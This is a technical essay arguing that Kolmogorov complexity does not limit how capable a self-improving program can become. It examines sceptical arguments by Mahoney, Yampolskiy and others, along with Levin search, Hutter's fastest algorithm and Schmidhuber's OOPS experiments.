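# Why description length is a poor proxy for capability in arguments about self-improving programs

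## Program length, capability and the argument that connects them

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which a program improves its own abilities, including its ability to make further improvements. Some sceptics argue that algorithmic information theory limits how far this process can go. This branch of mathematics measures the information in an object by its description length, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that receives nothing from outside can hardly increase its own description length, so the sceptics conclude that it cannot make itself much more intelligent. The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion follows only if a more capable program must have a longer description. Most people who make the argument say little or nothing about that assumption.

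### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer. It is the smallest possible description length of x. The string can be any sequence of bits, including the source code of another program. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and others proposed the definition in the 1960s, as Shen recounts in *Algorithmic information theory* (2014).

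A string of a million zeros has a tiny K, because a program that prints it needs only an instruction to print zeros and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits in binary. A string that records a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. This is because there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, and each prints at most one string. So of all million-bit strings, fewer than one in a million have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

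K(x) depends on the reference machine, meaning the language the programs are written in. A program in one language can run in another if an interpreter is put in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so switching reference machines changes K(x) by at most a constant. But the constant can be large. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) lists some ways to specify the text of *Hamlet*: the whole play, a compressed file, a one-line download command, or just the words "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who has memorized it. A machine with the play built in gives *Hamlet* a very short program, and the constant between that machine and an ordinary one is roughly the length of the compressed play. If the shortest descriptions of two programs differ by less than the constant, a change of language can reverse which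 description is longer.

K also doesn't account for running time. A ten-line program that takes a trillion years to print x counts the same as one that takes a second.

No algorithm can compute K. A compressed file gives an upper bound, because the file and its decompressor together form a program that outputs the original. But Chaitin proved that any given formal system has a threshold, and that the system contains no proof that any particular string's K exceeds it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put that threshold at often no more than a few thousand bits, compared with the terabytes of information in frontier AI models. So even if a large model's shortest description is very long, nobody should expect a proof that it is.

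### Why a closed program cannot lengthen itself

The theorem behind the sceptical argument is an inequality. For any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f and c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls this property information non-increase. To prove it, write down the shortest program for x, then the shortest program for f, and add a fixed piece of code that hands the output of one to the other. The whole thing prints f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) can be no longer. Now let x be the source code of a program p, and let f be the operation of running a program and collecting what it prints. That operation is the same for every p, so its length disappears into the constant. If p prints a successor q, then "run p" is already a complete description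 of q, and K(q) ≤ K(p) + c. It makes no difference how long p runs or how intricate q looks.

The bound holds for a closed system, meaning a program that receives no data and no true randomness from outside after it starts. If p reads outside data, a description of q by way of p must include those data too, which raises the bound. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that defines an artificial biology, runs a competition among 10^44 simulated organisms, and prints the winner. The winner may look far more elaborate than its ancestors, but its K is no greater than the program's, up to a constant, because the rules of the competition already determine it. If someone outside the simulation makes a few million random changes to it, K rises sharply, because a description now has to list them.

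Repeated rewriting adds little to a program's description length. The original program and the number n are enough to describe the nth program in a chain of successors, and Hutter's bound for describing n is about log n + 2 log log n bits. A million generations of rewriting therefore add at most about 29 bits, plus a constant.

### The argument in steps

Several people have argued that this bound limits self-improvement. Matt Mahoney included the argument among those against recursive self-improvement (RSI) in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 message to the SL4 mailing list. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy repeated it in a 2015 survey of the field, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. In 2023 the Twitter user @atroyn spelled it out in a thread, most of which survives in a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov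 complexity and recursive self improvement*. Their statements combine into the following argument.

1. The self-improving program is closed. Mahoney wrote, in a later message that Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, quotes, that RSI "does not make use of external information not available at the start".
2. A closed program cannot write a successor with a longer shortest description, apart from a constant. In Mahoney's words, "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity", a Turing machine being the standard mathematical model of a computer.
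3. A more capable program has a longer shortest description. **This is the step that carries the weight.** Yampolskiy writes of inventing "a more capable and so a more complex system". For @atroyn, "a more intelligent program p2 necessarily has more complexity than a less intelligent p1".
4. Therefore a closed program cannot write a more capable successor. Self-improvement would need p1 to emit a p2 of greater complexity, and @atroyn concludes: "but this is a contradiction."

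The resulting claim, that the length of a closed system's shortest description limits its capability, needs a name; "length ceiling" will do.

It is striking how little support the claim that more capable means longer gets from these authors. Mahoney's list does not contain it. The line about Turing machines stands there with three other arguments against RSI and four in favour, and the reader has to supply the link between algorithmic complexity and intelligence. (Mahoney was also asking a question, namely whether anyone had a working model of RSI.)

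Yampolskiy links program length to capability with the words "and so". That inference depends on how intelligence relates to the minimum source code needed to support it, which the same survey lists as unresolved. Yampolskiy also reports Mahoney's proof that complexity grows no faster than log n along a chain of n successors, and takes it to imply that very little gain in knowledge is possible in practice. This again treats length as a measure of knowledge without an argument. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a shorter paper by Yampolskiy, suggests that if intelligence has an upper limit, systems that reach it will shrink their source code to gain speed, down to the smallest program with that level of ability. Such systems could lose a great deal of code without becoming less capable.

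In the thread, @atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. @atroyn argues that predicting more of the world, more accurately, means expressing more of its complexity, so a better predictor must itself be more complex. As a check, @atroyn supposes that a program p0 is less complex than p1 but predicts equally well. Then p1's complexity was not the minimum for that level of intelligence, which contradicts the thread's assumption that it was.

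Yudkowsky describes and rejects another argument for the same claim, based on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. No program solves it for all programs. If a solver gets the answer right for every program up to a certain size, that size can exceed the solver's own complexity by at most a small constant. This seems to imply that a program must gain complexity to gain mathematical ability.

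The argument is still in use. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) uses Kolmogorov complexity to show that no architecture with a fixed description, fixed rules of change and a fixed starting state can generate a history containing irreducible new information. Coupling finitely many such agents does not remove this bound, and they conclude that going beyond it requires persistent external memory. This is the same bound on closed programs, and it is a result about intelligence only if one assumes that open-ended intelligence consists in accumulating such information.

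Other recent authors are more guarded. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a complexity threshold may govern self-improving language models, and mentions Kolmogorov complexity as a possible formal proxy. But no single number currently measures the complexity of such a model, so the paper defines the threshold without reference to length, by whether the system can form and use a sufficiently complete description of the thing it is improving. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept that processing cannot create information, but write that information conservation "sets a ceiling; it does not choose an empirical method". They argue that, with finite resources, different procedures make different parts of the same information usable. They have doubts about self-improvement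 for a separate reason, which is that a model that learns only to reproduce its own output has no independent test of what counts as better.

Ebtekar and colleagues give what is probably the soundest version of the argument. They compare predictors with an ideal predictor that favours short programs and can use all the information already available. A rival algorithm can beat that ideal by no more than the information its own code already contains about the data, and running an algorithm does not produce such information. This limits knowledge of particular facts one has never observed, but whether it also limits skill is a separate question.

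### Three quantities that people call length

The argument is appealing partly because people use the words "length" and "complexity" for quantities that have little to do with each other.

The bound on closed programs concerns the length of the shortest program with a given behaviour. A predictor's behaviour is a function from observations to predictions, so the relevant length is that of the shortest program that computes this function, even if the actual source code is much longer because it contains, for example, ten megabytes of comments.

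A model's file size is different from its description length. A neural network's file holds its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. Zenil and colleagues tested language models stored at 1.9 to 8.5 bits per parameter. Across that range, a network with 35 billion parameters would fill about 8 to 37 gigabytes. These sizes are at best upper bounds on the length of the shortest description of the file's contents. Finzi and colleagues warn that counting the stored parameters can greatly overestimate the information in them, especially for a large model trained on little data, and they prefer to encode the training process that produced them. If a short training program and a modest dataset reproduce the file exactly, together they are a description of it, whatever its size.

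A system's skill at compressing data is also different from its program length. A program that predicts well can compress well, since a message to which it assigns probability P takes about log(1/P) bits to store. Compression skill and program length are easy to confuse because both are measured in bits, but the length of a compressor's output doesn't indicate the length of the compressor. Compression is a capability, and neural networks are very good at it. @atroyn's thread moves from this skill to program length when it goes from predicting more of the world to expressing more of its complexity, and then to being a more complex program.

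### Capability and running time

From here on, capability means how well a program scores on stated tasks within a stated limit on running time. The limit is needed because, without it, a program p that can write and run a successor q already has all of q's abilities, since p can eventually do whatever q does by building and running q. Mahoney's list includes an argument of this sort (an agent able to produce a more intelligent one "would already be that smart"), and Yampolskiy offers a version as a proof by contradiction. The argument fails under a time limit. If each program has an hour per problem and p needs a year to build q, then q can solve problems within the hour that p cannot.

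In Yampolskiy's summary, Mahoney's own formal model of self-improvement defines a goal as a function G that assigns a score to each output. P(t) is the output of program P if it halts within t steps, and 0 otherwise. The model compares G(Q(t)) with G(P(t)) to decide whether Q improves on P. These scores depend on running time, which K does not measure, so a bound on K yields a bound on the scores only with a further premise connecting them. The premise offered is "more capable means longer".

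Part of that premise can be tested logically, by checking whether a conclusion about a program's length follows from its capability. Theorems about very short programs with very general powers also provide evidence, as do experiments in which systems train on games or on problems they set themselves, and the sizes and benchmark scores of released models. If the premise fails, a closed program's self-improvement may have no limit, or it may be limited by computation instead of length.

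## Whether a more capable program must be longer

A more capable program does not logically have to be longer, because it is easy to find pairs of programs in which the better one is shorter.

Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 999 is a task with a million possible questions. Program A answers them all correctly, and in most programming languages it is a single line, a few hundred bits at most. Program B's answer is one too high on 10,000 randomly scattered questions and correct on the rest, so it scores 99% to A's 100%.

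A description of B must contain the rule for addition and identify the questions B gets wrong. There are about 2^80,800 ways to pick 10,000 questions out of a million, so it takes about 81,000 bits to specify one set. A few of these sets have a pattern that allows a shorter description, but nearly all, like nearly all records of coin tosses, do not. B's shortest description is therefore more than a hundred times as long as A's, even though B is the worse program. If B's wrong answers are random numbers, each adds another 11 bits, for a total of about 190,000.

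Errors don't always add much length. A program that gives a wrong answer whenever the first number ends in 37 also fails on exactly 10,000 questions, but its description needs only one extra condition. Length also doesn't fall steadily as the score rises. The table gives the number of bits needed to specify where randomly scattered off-by-one errors are.

| Score | Wrong answers | Bits needed to locate them |
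|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 11,400 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 80,800 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 469,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 0 |

A program that is always one too high gets everything wrong and is about as short as the correct one.

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the same point about predictors. An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for every hypothesis and revises them as evidence comes in. The starting probabilities can follow a simple rule, such as Solomonoff's, which favours hypotheses with short programs. Even with an approximation scheme to make the reasoner computable, the whole program is not very large. A description of a flawed reasoner has to include the particular mistakes it makes on each set of observations. Flawed reasoners can therefore be almost arbitrarily complex, and all of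 them predict worse than the ideal one.

A commenter on the post gives a more everyday example. One program stores a hundred measured positions of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. Another computes a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program needs fewer numbers and predicts better. The same commenter identifies an error in @atroyn's check, which uses a simpler program p0. K(p1) is the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly as p1 does, not the shortest that predicts equally well, so there is no contradiction if a simpler p0 has the same accuracy.

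The bound on closed programs also allows B to write A, since the inequality K(A) ≤ K(B) + c holds by about 80,000 bits. B needs only a way to detect its errors, such as checking each sum against the result of counting up one at a time, which takes a few more lines of code.

### Description length without ability

A longer program also needn't be more capable. Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, as Yudkowsky points out in *Complexity and Intelligence*, so the fastest way to raise a program's complexity is to make purposeless changes to it. If someone changes a program according to a compact criterion of what is better, a description of the result can state the criterion instead of listing each change. A program with a microphone could gain a million bits of complexity within seconds by recording static, without getting better at anything.

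The recent theorem of Hegelich and colleagues on open-ended intelligence has this problem. It requires that the complexity of a system's history eventually exceed about 2 log₂ n bits after n steps. A system that recorded one coin toss per step would easily meet this requirement, because its history would have a complexity of about n bits. They intend the steps to encode "genuinely new semantic discrimination", but K doesn't measure whether new bits mean anything.

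Two contributors to the discussion of Mahoney's question described opposite cases, one where length grows without ability and one where ability grows with little added length. Peter de Blanc imagined a machine that builds copies of itself and raises a stored model number by one each time. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the first or simpler, so somewhere in the endless chain a machine must build one more complex than itself. De Blanc intended this as a counterexample to the claim that no machine can do so, and it works if the claim leaves out the additive constant. But all the added complexity is in the model number. Thomas McCabe replied that a billion PCs probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, which says little about how useful they are. If the PCs are identical, even that overstates the difference, since the number "one billion" takes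 only 30 bits to write.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration compares the universe with the Earth. A program that simulates the whole universe needs only the laws of physics, which might take 500 bits. A program that prints only the Earth needs those laws and also the Earth's location, which takes a great many bits to specify in a large enough universe. The Earth then has a longer description than the universe that contains it. The figure of 500 bits is a guess, and nobody knows whether a program could compute the universe exactly, but the same is true of simpler objects, such as strings of bits. A short program can print every 1,000-bit string in order, but a program that prints one particular string usually needs about 1,000 bits.

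The essay then imagines a 400-bit program whose simulated universe produces a civilization spanning many galaxies. After an immense time, the program displays a problem across the sky, with instructions for sending back an answer. Everything the civilization has learned counts as 400 bits. The human who wrote the program has a far higher complexity, because it takes many bits to pick out one particular brain. For the same reason, a single mind within the civilization has a far higher complexity than the whole civilization. Yudkowsky asks which would be more powerful, that one complex mind or the simple civilization it belongs to. No one has shown that such a short program exists, but anyone who holds that capability requires length has to say that it can't, and algorithmic information theory gives no reason to think it can't.

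The argument from the halting problem needs a separate answer, because a solver's complexity does limit the size of the programs whose halting it can decide. Yudkowsky replies that this is only an upper limit, and that nearly all programs fall far below it. He calls the inference from more complexity to more ability "formally a non-sequitur". Strictly, the sceptics need the converse, that more ability requires more complexity. That fails too, because a program below its limit can improve without growing.

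Yudkowsky underestimates the best programs. Some Turing machine with 500 states, the entries in its table of rules, can decide halting for all machines with 50, though he expresses disbelief in his essay that any could. There are fewer than 2^800 machines with 50 states on a two-symbol tape, so the number of them that halt fits into 800 bits. A machine with this number built in can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will never stop. A 500-state machine has ample room for this. But nobody knows the number, and no short program can compute it.

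Yudkowsky thinks a program can't get such knowledge by looking at the world, at least in mathematics. A closed program with unlimited memory can write out every sensory experience it might have within some number of steps, together with its own reaction to each. If it would recognise a proof on seeing one, it can therefore find that proof without senses. A light in the sky that flashed true answers to halting questions would help only a program built to trust the light. Yudkowsky does accept one remote limit, which is that a self-improving mind without senses shouldn't be able to work out the hundredth Busy Beaver number, the greatest number of steps a 100-state machine can run before it stops.

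### The shortest program for each score

A sceptic can make a more defensible claim about the shortest program that reaches each score. For a fixed test and time limit, let L(c) be the smallest K(q) among all programs q that score at least c. Then L(c) never falls as c rises. Every program that scores at least 90 also scores at least 80, so the shortest program for 80 can't be longer than the shortest for 90. One commenter on the LessWrong post reads @atroyn's argument this way. On that reading, p1 is the shortest program with its level of accuracy, and no program that is more accurate can be shorter.

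This is true, but it applies to very few programs. Others in the same discussion reply that a first self-improving program written by people is unlikely to be the shortest possible for its score, and that its successor may not be either. Program B is about 80,000 bits longer than the minimum for a score of 99%. "Never falls" also allows L to stay flat, and length is no obstacle to a closed program whose next improvement needs no extra bits.

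In fact L can't climb far on any test that a program can administer. Suppose that a program T can run a candidate on the test's questions, stop it at the time limit and return its score. Now write a second program that goes through all possible programs in order of length, hands each one to T, and prints the first that scores at least c. A description of this searcher consists of T, the number c and a fixed loop. So if any program at all can reach the score c,

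L(c) ≤ K(T) + K(c) + constant.

For the addition test, T takes a few hundred bits. It goes through the million pairs and compares each answer with the true sum. The number c takes at most about 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where it ends.

Even the term for c is unnecessary. Within t steps a program can read at most t bits of its own code, so the searcher needs to try only finitely many candidates before printing the best. The highest-scoring program on this test, within this time limit, therefore has a complexity of at most K(T) plus a constant. Since L never decreases as the score rises, no lower score requires more than this. A closed program whose source code contains the test can therefore print the program that scores highest on it without violating the bound on closed programs.

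The searcher is a short description of an excellent test-taker, but it would do terribly on the test itself. It would have to search for the winning program and then run it, and would miss the deadline by a long way. If the winning program is 1,000 bits long, as many as 10^301 candidates come before it. At a billion billion candidates per second, that search would take more than 10^275 years. Searches that divide running time among candidates more efficiently avoid some of this waste, but they also become very slow when the winning program is long. The winning program is the shortest file that does the job before the deadline, and that file might be many gigabytes long even though a few hundred bits describe it.

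If the sceptic meant file size, the argument still fails, because the bound on closed programs doesn't restrict file size. Under a deadline, the size of the smallest file that reaches a score may well rise steeply with the score. But a closed program can write bigger files whenever it has the time and memory, and even a ten-line program can print a terabyte. The argument works only if "length" has one meaning for which closed programs can't increase it and better programs must have more of it. File size doesn't meet the first condition. K does, but better programs don't need more K than the test itself contains.

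Addition shows how file size and running time trade off. A table of all the sums takes 11 million bits (a million entries of 11 bits each) and gives any answer in a single look-up, while the rule for addition takes a few hundred bits and a few steps per digit. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of a child who knows every two-digit and three-digit product by heart and so never has to multiply. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) notes that a table of replies to sentences would answer in constant time, but its size would grow exponentially with the length of the sentences. A correct table has almost the same K as the rule, since a short program can fill it in. A program that replaces its rule with a table becomes faster, but it needs more storage, as well as time to compute the entries.

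The sceptic can still argue that finding good programs may take too much computation. In a footnote to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the mathematician Gil Kalai suggests that an efficient program for humanlike conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find. The essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* similarly conjectures that programs for artificial general intelligence may be intractable to produce from scratch because they have a high Levin complexity. An object's Levin complexity is the minimum, over all programs that produce it, of the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. The essay bases this hypothesis on suggestive relations between general intelligence and a class of hard computational problems.

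### Tables that pass by luck

If capability means a score on stated tasks, a table that answers every question in time is capable, even if it just happens to contain the right answers and has no skill behind it. The searcher could stop at such a table, which is a valid objection when the test covers only a sample of the questions that matter, because a high score may then be weak evidence of performance on the rest.

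Searching in order of length gives some protection. The table of sums is 11 million bits long, so the searcher reaches the rule for addition far sooner. Short programs seldom pass a long test by luck, because there are few of them. Suppose the testers draw 70,000 questions at random. A program that is wrong on 1% or more of all questions has a chance of at most 0.99^70,000 of answering them all correctly. There are fewer than 2^1,001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, so the chance that any of the bad ones passes is below one in ten thousand. However, if each question takes 20 bits to write down, the random sample adds 1.4 million bits to K(T). A closed program could generate its questions from a short formula instead, but the guarantee would be weaker, since some short program might exploit the formula.

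A lookup table for conversation would be absurdly large. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* allows up to 10^20 bits for any exchange in which one person judges whether another is conscious, and imagines a table with a reply for every possible history. The table is finite, so computability doesn't rule out passing Turing's test of humanlike conversation, but the table wouldn't fit in the observable universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) considers a smaller table, covering conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. It would need 10^400 entries and about 10^403 bits, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Even arithmetic soon requires tables too large to build. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* adapts the philosopher John Searle's imagined room, in which a man answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook,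 so that the man only has to add lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A table for that task would need 10^200 entries.

The 2011 paper also considers the possibility that nothing much better than the table exists. Any program that passed would then need an amount of time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This would give the sceptics' premise some support, but the paper reports no compelling evidence for this possibility and little hope of proving it even if it is true. Language models stored in files measured in gigabytes now hold long conversations.

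Another reply is to count length against the system. According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), David Dowe proposed requiring a machine that takes the Turing test to also have a compressed representation of its subject, which rules out tables. Choi defines intelligence density as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of its description. A table of the hundred single-digit products scores about 0.01, and the conversation table about 10^-400. In this scheme, a system "knows" a subject if its number of independent outputs can grow without limit while its description stays the same length.

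Choi's proposal is a definition, so it can't settle how length and ability are related in practice, and it has some odd results. Under it, a circuit that adds fixed-width numbers without error does not know addition, because adding wider numbers takes more gates. Still, the proposal links length to intelligence as directly as @atroyn's thread does, though in the opposite direction.

A few lines of code that carry out addition can replace a table of a million sums, so a more capable program need not be longer. The intuition that better systems must contain more probably comes from systems built out of tables. The essay *Artificial Addition* imagines a world in which nobody has discovered the rules of arithmetic, and experts type sums into calculators by hand for numbers from zero to one hundred. Extending the range to 999 would take them from about 10,000 entries to a million. The sceptics'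 premise would look obvious to these experts, because every better calculator they had built would contain more entries.

### What length does limit

Some tables follow no rule. Suppose a test asks for the telephone numbers of 10,000 people, and a phone company assigned the ten-digit numbers at random. Each number takes about 33 bits, so all of them take about 332,000. A closed program whose shortest description is 100,000 bits long can give about 3,000 of them correctly. Apart from lucky guesses, more running time or rewriting will not raise its score. On this test L(c) rises in proportion to c, as the sceptics assume. The inequality for L(c) still holds, but T now has to contain the telephone numbers to mark the answers, so K(T) is also about 332,000 bits.

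The length of the test's shortest description therefore separates two kinds of improvement. If a short program can pose the questions and check the answers, as in arithmetic or chess, a closed program can in principle derive the skill, given enough time. If the answers are arbitrary facts about the world, they have to be in the program from the start or come in from outside. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same distinction in *Complexity and Intelligence*, where he says that looking at the actual stars is a good way to find out where in the universe one is, but teaches little mathematics that one couldn't learn inside a large enough simulation.

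Most practical tasks need both facts and reasoning. A doctor has to know which diseases are common in the district, which nobody can work out by reasoning alone, and also has to reason from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis. A program that already stores the facts it needs could keep improving its reasoning without any new facts. How much space facts take up is an empirical question, and researchers have measured how many language models store per parameter.

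The number of halting machines, which the 500-state machine needed, is a fact of mathematics, but like the telephone numbers, it can't be computed by a program much shorter than itself, however long the program runs. Legg (2006) proved a similar limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, and it is the best formal support for the sceptics. A computable predictor able to learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Legg concludes that "only very complex algorithms can be truly powerful predictors". But he also proved that the individual sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are practically impossible to compute, so the theorem doesn't require a long program for predicting sequences that something could generate in a reasonable time.

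## Universal search: a short program for any problem with checkable answers

Legg's theorem concerns prediction, where a program must answer before the answer can be checked. In many other problems, a program can check an answer before giving it. One multiplication shows whether two numbers are the factors of a third, and a proof checker can go through a proof line by line. For such problems, a single short program is as fast as the best possible solver, apart from a constant factor. The computer scientist Leonid Levin published the idea in 1973, and the method is now called Levin search.

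### Sharing time among all programs

Levin search runs every possible program at once, giving shorter programs more of the computing time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes it as giving a program p of length l(p) bits a fraction 2^−l(p) of the time. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Whenever a program prints something, the search checks whether the output solves the problem, and it stops at the first correct answer. The check is essential because most programs print nonsense. Programs that run forever use up only their own share of the time.

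By the Kraft inequality, the shares never add up to more than the whole, provided that no program is the beginning of another. If a coin toss decides each bit, the chance of writing program p is 2^−l(p). Since no program is the beginning of another, a sequence of tosses can produce only one program, so the chances add up to at most 1.

Now suppose that p solves the problem, and that running p and checking its output takes t steps. Since p gets one step in every 2^l(p), it finishes by the time the whole search has taken

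2^l(p) × t

steps. The search may stop earlier if another program succeeds first. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including the fastest.

A real computer can't run infinitely many programs in parallel. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works in rounds, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In a round with budget B, each program p of up to log B bits runs for at most B × 2^−l(p) steps. The round takes at most B steps in total, and all rounds so far take less than 2B. The final budget is less than twice what the successful program needed, so working in rounds increases the total number of steps by at most a factor of four. The pseudocode is about eight lines long for any problem.

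The factor 2^l(p) is enormous for all but the shortest solvers. The table shows how long the parallel version could take at 10^18 steps per second.

| Length of the solver | Search time per step of the solver's own running time | Search time for a solver that takes a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 microsecond | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 1 second | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 14 days | 38,000 years |
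| 100 bits | 40,000 years | 40 billion years |

Each extra bit doubles the time, and 100 bits is only about 12 characters of text.

The exponent is the length of the solver that the search has to find, while the search program itself stays the same length. A closed program can therefore start with Levin search, spend 13 days finding a 60-bit solver, and keep it. After that, each problem takes only the solver's own running time. The first program to print a correct answer may contain just that answer and be useless for anything else, so to find a general solver, the search has to test each candidate on many examples.

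### Levin complexity and hard-to-find proofs

Levin complexity, Kt, puts length and running time on one scale. For an answer w to a problem x, Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, also counts the time needed to check the answer:

Kt(w|x) = the minimum of l(p) + log T,

taken over all programs p that produce w from x, where T is the number of steps needed to produce w and check it. The logarithm has base 2, so one more bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the time. A 60-bit program that takes 2^20 steps scores 80. A 50-bit program that takes 2^40 steps scores 90, so here the longer program is the better one.

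Levin search takes about 2^k steps to produce and check every answer whose Kt is at most k. Kt is thus the logarithm of the search time, and unlike K, it is computable. It can also measure the difficulty of a single problem, such as finding a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas complexity theory usually deals with how difficulty grows across an infinite family of problems.

A shorter proof can be harder to find than a longer one because the search goes in order of Kt, not the answer's length. For example, if N is a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes, the shortest proof that N isn't prime is one of its factors. That factor is only 300 digits long, but finding it with standard methods would take far longer than a human lifetime. A much longer proof uses the fact that dividing 2^(p−1) by an odd prime p leaves a remainder of 1. Computing the corresponding remainder for N takes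 about 2,000 squarings of 600-digit numbers, and if the result isn't 1, the record of the calculation proves that N isn't prime. The record has more than a million digits, but a program of a few lines can write it in about a second.

### The fastest program can be among the shortest

Levin search needs a quick way to check answers, and for some problems nobody has one that is quicker than solving the problem again. Hutter's 2002 algorithm deals with such cases by checking programs instead of answers. It starts from a formal specification of the task, which can be any program that does it correctly, however slowly. A tenth of its time goes to listing proofs in a formal system and picking out those that show that some program p always agrees with the specification and runs within a time bound t_p. Another tenth goes to computing these bounds for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes to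 running whichever program has the lowest bound so far. For an input x, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

for every program p that has such a proof. For example, nobody knows whether two n × n grids of numbers can be multiplied in about n² log n steps. If a program provably does this, Hutter's algorithm already matches it on large grids to within a factor of 5, even though no one has found the program.

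Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, reports that the factor of 5 can be brought as close to 1 as one likes. But the exponential search time remains in the additive constant c_p, which is larger than 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. For a 1,000-bit proof, about two lines of text, c_p exceeds 10^300 steps, too many to be negligible in any computation that anyone will ever run. Chedid proposes a variant whose bound has no exponential term, but the derivation assumes that the search ends within t_p(x) steps. The variant still can't reach a 1,000-bit proof until its budget exceeds 2^1,000 steps.

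Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a function is also among the shortest that provably compute it. The shortest such program can be given to Hutter's algorithm as the specification. The combination is longer by only a fixed amount of code, and its running time has the same bound as before. (Strictly, the proof system can't prove the combination correct, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids.) A longer program can avoid the huge constants, which matters a lot under a time limit. But once the inputs are large enough, extra length doesn't improve the rate at which running time grows.

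This result depends on the restriction to provable programs. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because every program that solves them has a faster alternative. The programs in this sequence grow longer, and no algorithm can generate the sequence. Blum's speed-up theorem therefore supports the sceptics for these problems, where continued gains in speed require ever longer programs. It also rules out any version of Hutter's result that covers all correct programs. Speed-up is more limited for problems with quickly checkable answers, because no single program can beat Levin search by more than a constant factor, however large the inputs.

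### Reusing earlier solutions

Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that a search could shrink its constant factor by reusing programs it had already found. As Chedid explains, a new solver can consist largely of references to stored programs, and a reference takes far fewer bits than the code it replaces. If this shortens a solver from 100 bits to 60, the search becomes about a trillion times faster.

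Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes OOPS, a system built on this principle. OOPS works through a series of tasks in order and permanently stores the programs that succeed. For each new task, it divides its time equally between programs that begin with the most recent successful program and programs that start from scratch. New programs can call, copy or edit stored ones. They can also change the probabilities of the instructions that come after them, which redirects the search as it runs.

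Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. OOPS started with about 70 simple instructions, and in a week on a personal computer it couldn't get beyond three disks. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier exercise, writing n ones followed by n twos. OOPS found a general program for this in about 0.3 days. Within another three days or so, it found a ten-instruction program for the Towers of Hanoi and solved every case up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves.

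The Hanoi program's first three instructions raise the probability of the instructions that the earlier program used, and this sped up the search by a factor of about a thousand. The Hanoi program doesn't call the earlier one.

OOPS doesn't invent its own warm-up exercises, and Schmidhuber attributes its speed-up to external information contained in the order of the tasks. A badly chosen order can waste more time than it saves. Schmidhuber also raised the starting probabilities of some useful instructions by hand. A description of both tasks and their order would probably take only a few thousand bits, which a closed program could contain from the start, but it is hard to know which bits will help.

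Even a perfectly efficient search of this kind soon reaches physical limits. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the highest speed physics allows, might take a minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. An additional 300-bit program would remain out of reach for centuries.

### Whether the constants must be large

In a 2021 talk, Levin asked whether the constants have to be so large. One of his examples is the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Every other problem with quickly checkable answers reduces to this one. He asked whether every program for it can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of networks, or whether some "perfect" program can't. Nobody knows whether a perfect program exists, but if one does, no rival of any length could beat it tenfold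 on more than a finite number of networks.

Levin doubts the usual assumption that the constants must be huge, because mathematicians have proved results such as Fermat's Last Theorem with brains that evolved for jumping about in trees. "We must have some quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms built-in", he writes. Each wasted bit doubles the search time, so such a guesser needs a language in which useful ideas are short. Levin sees a hint of such a language in how widely people agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, though he calls this just a feeling.

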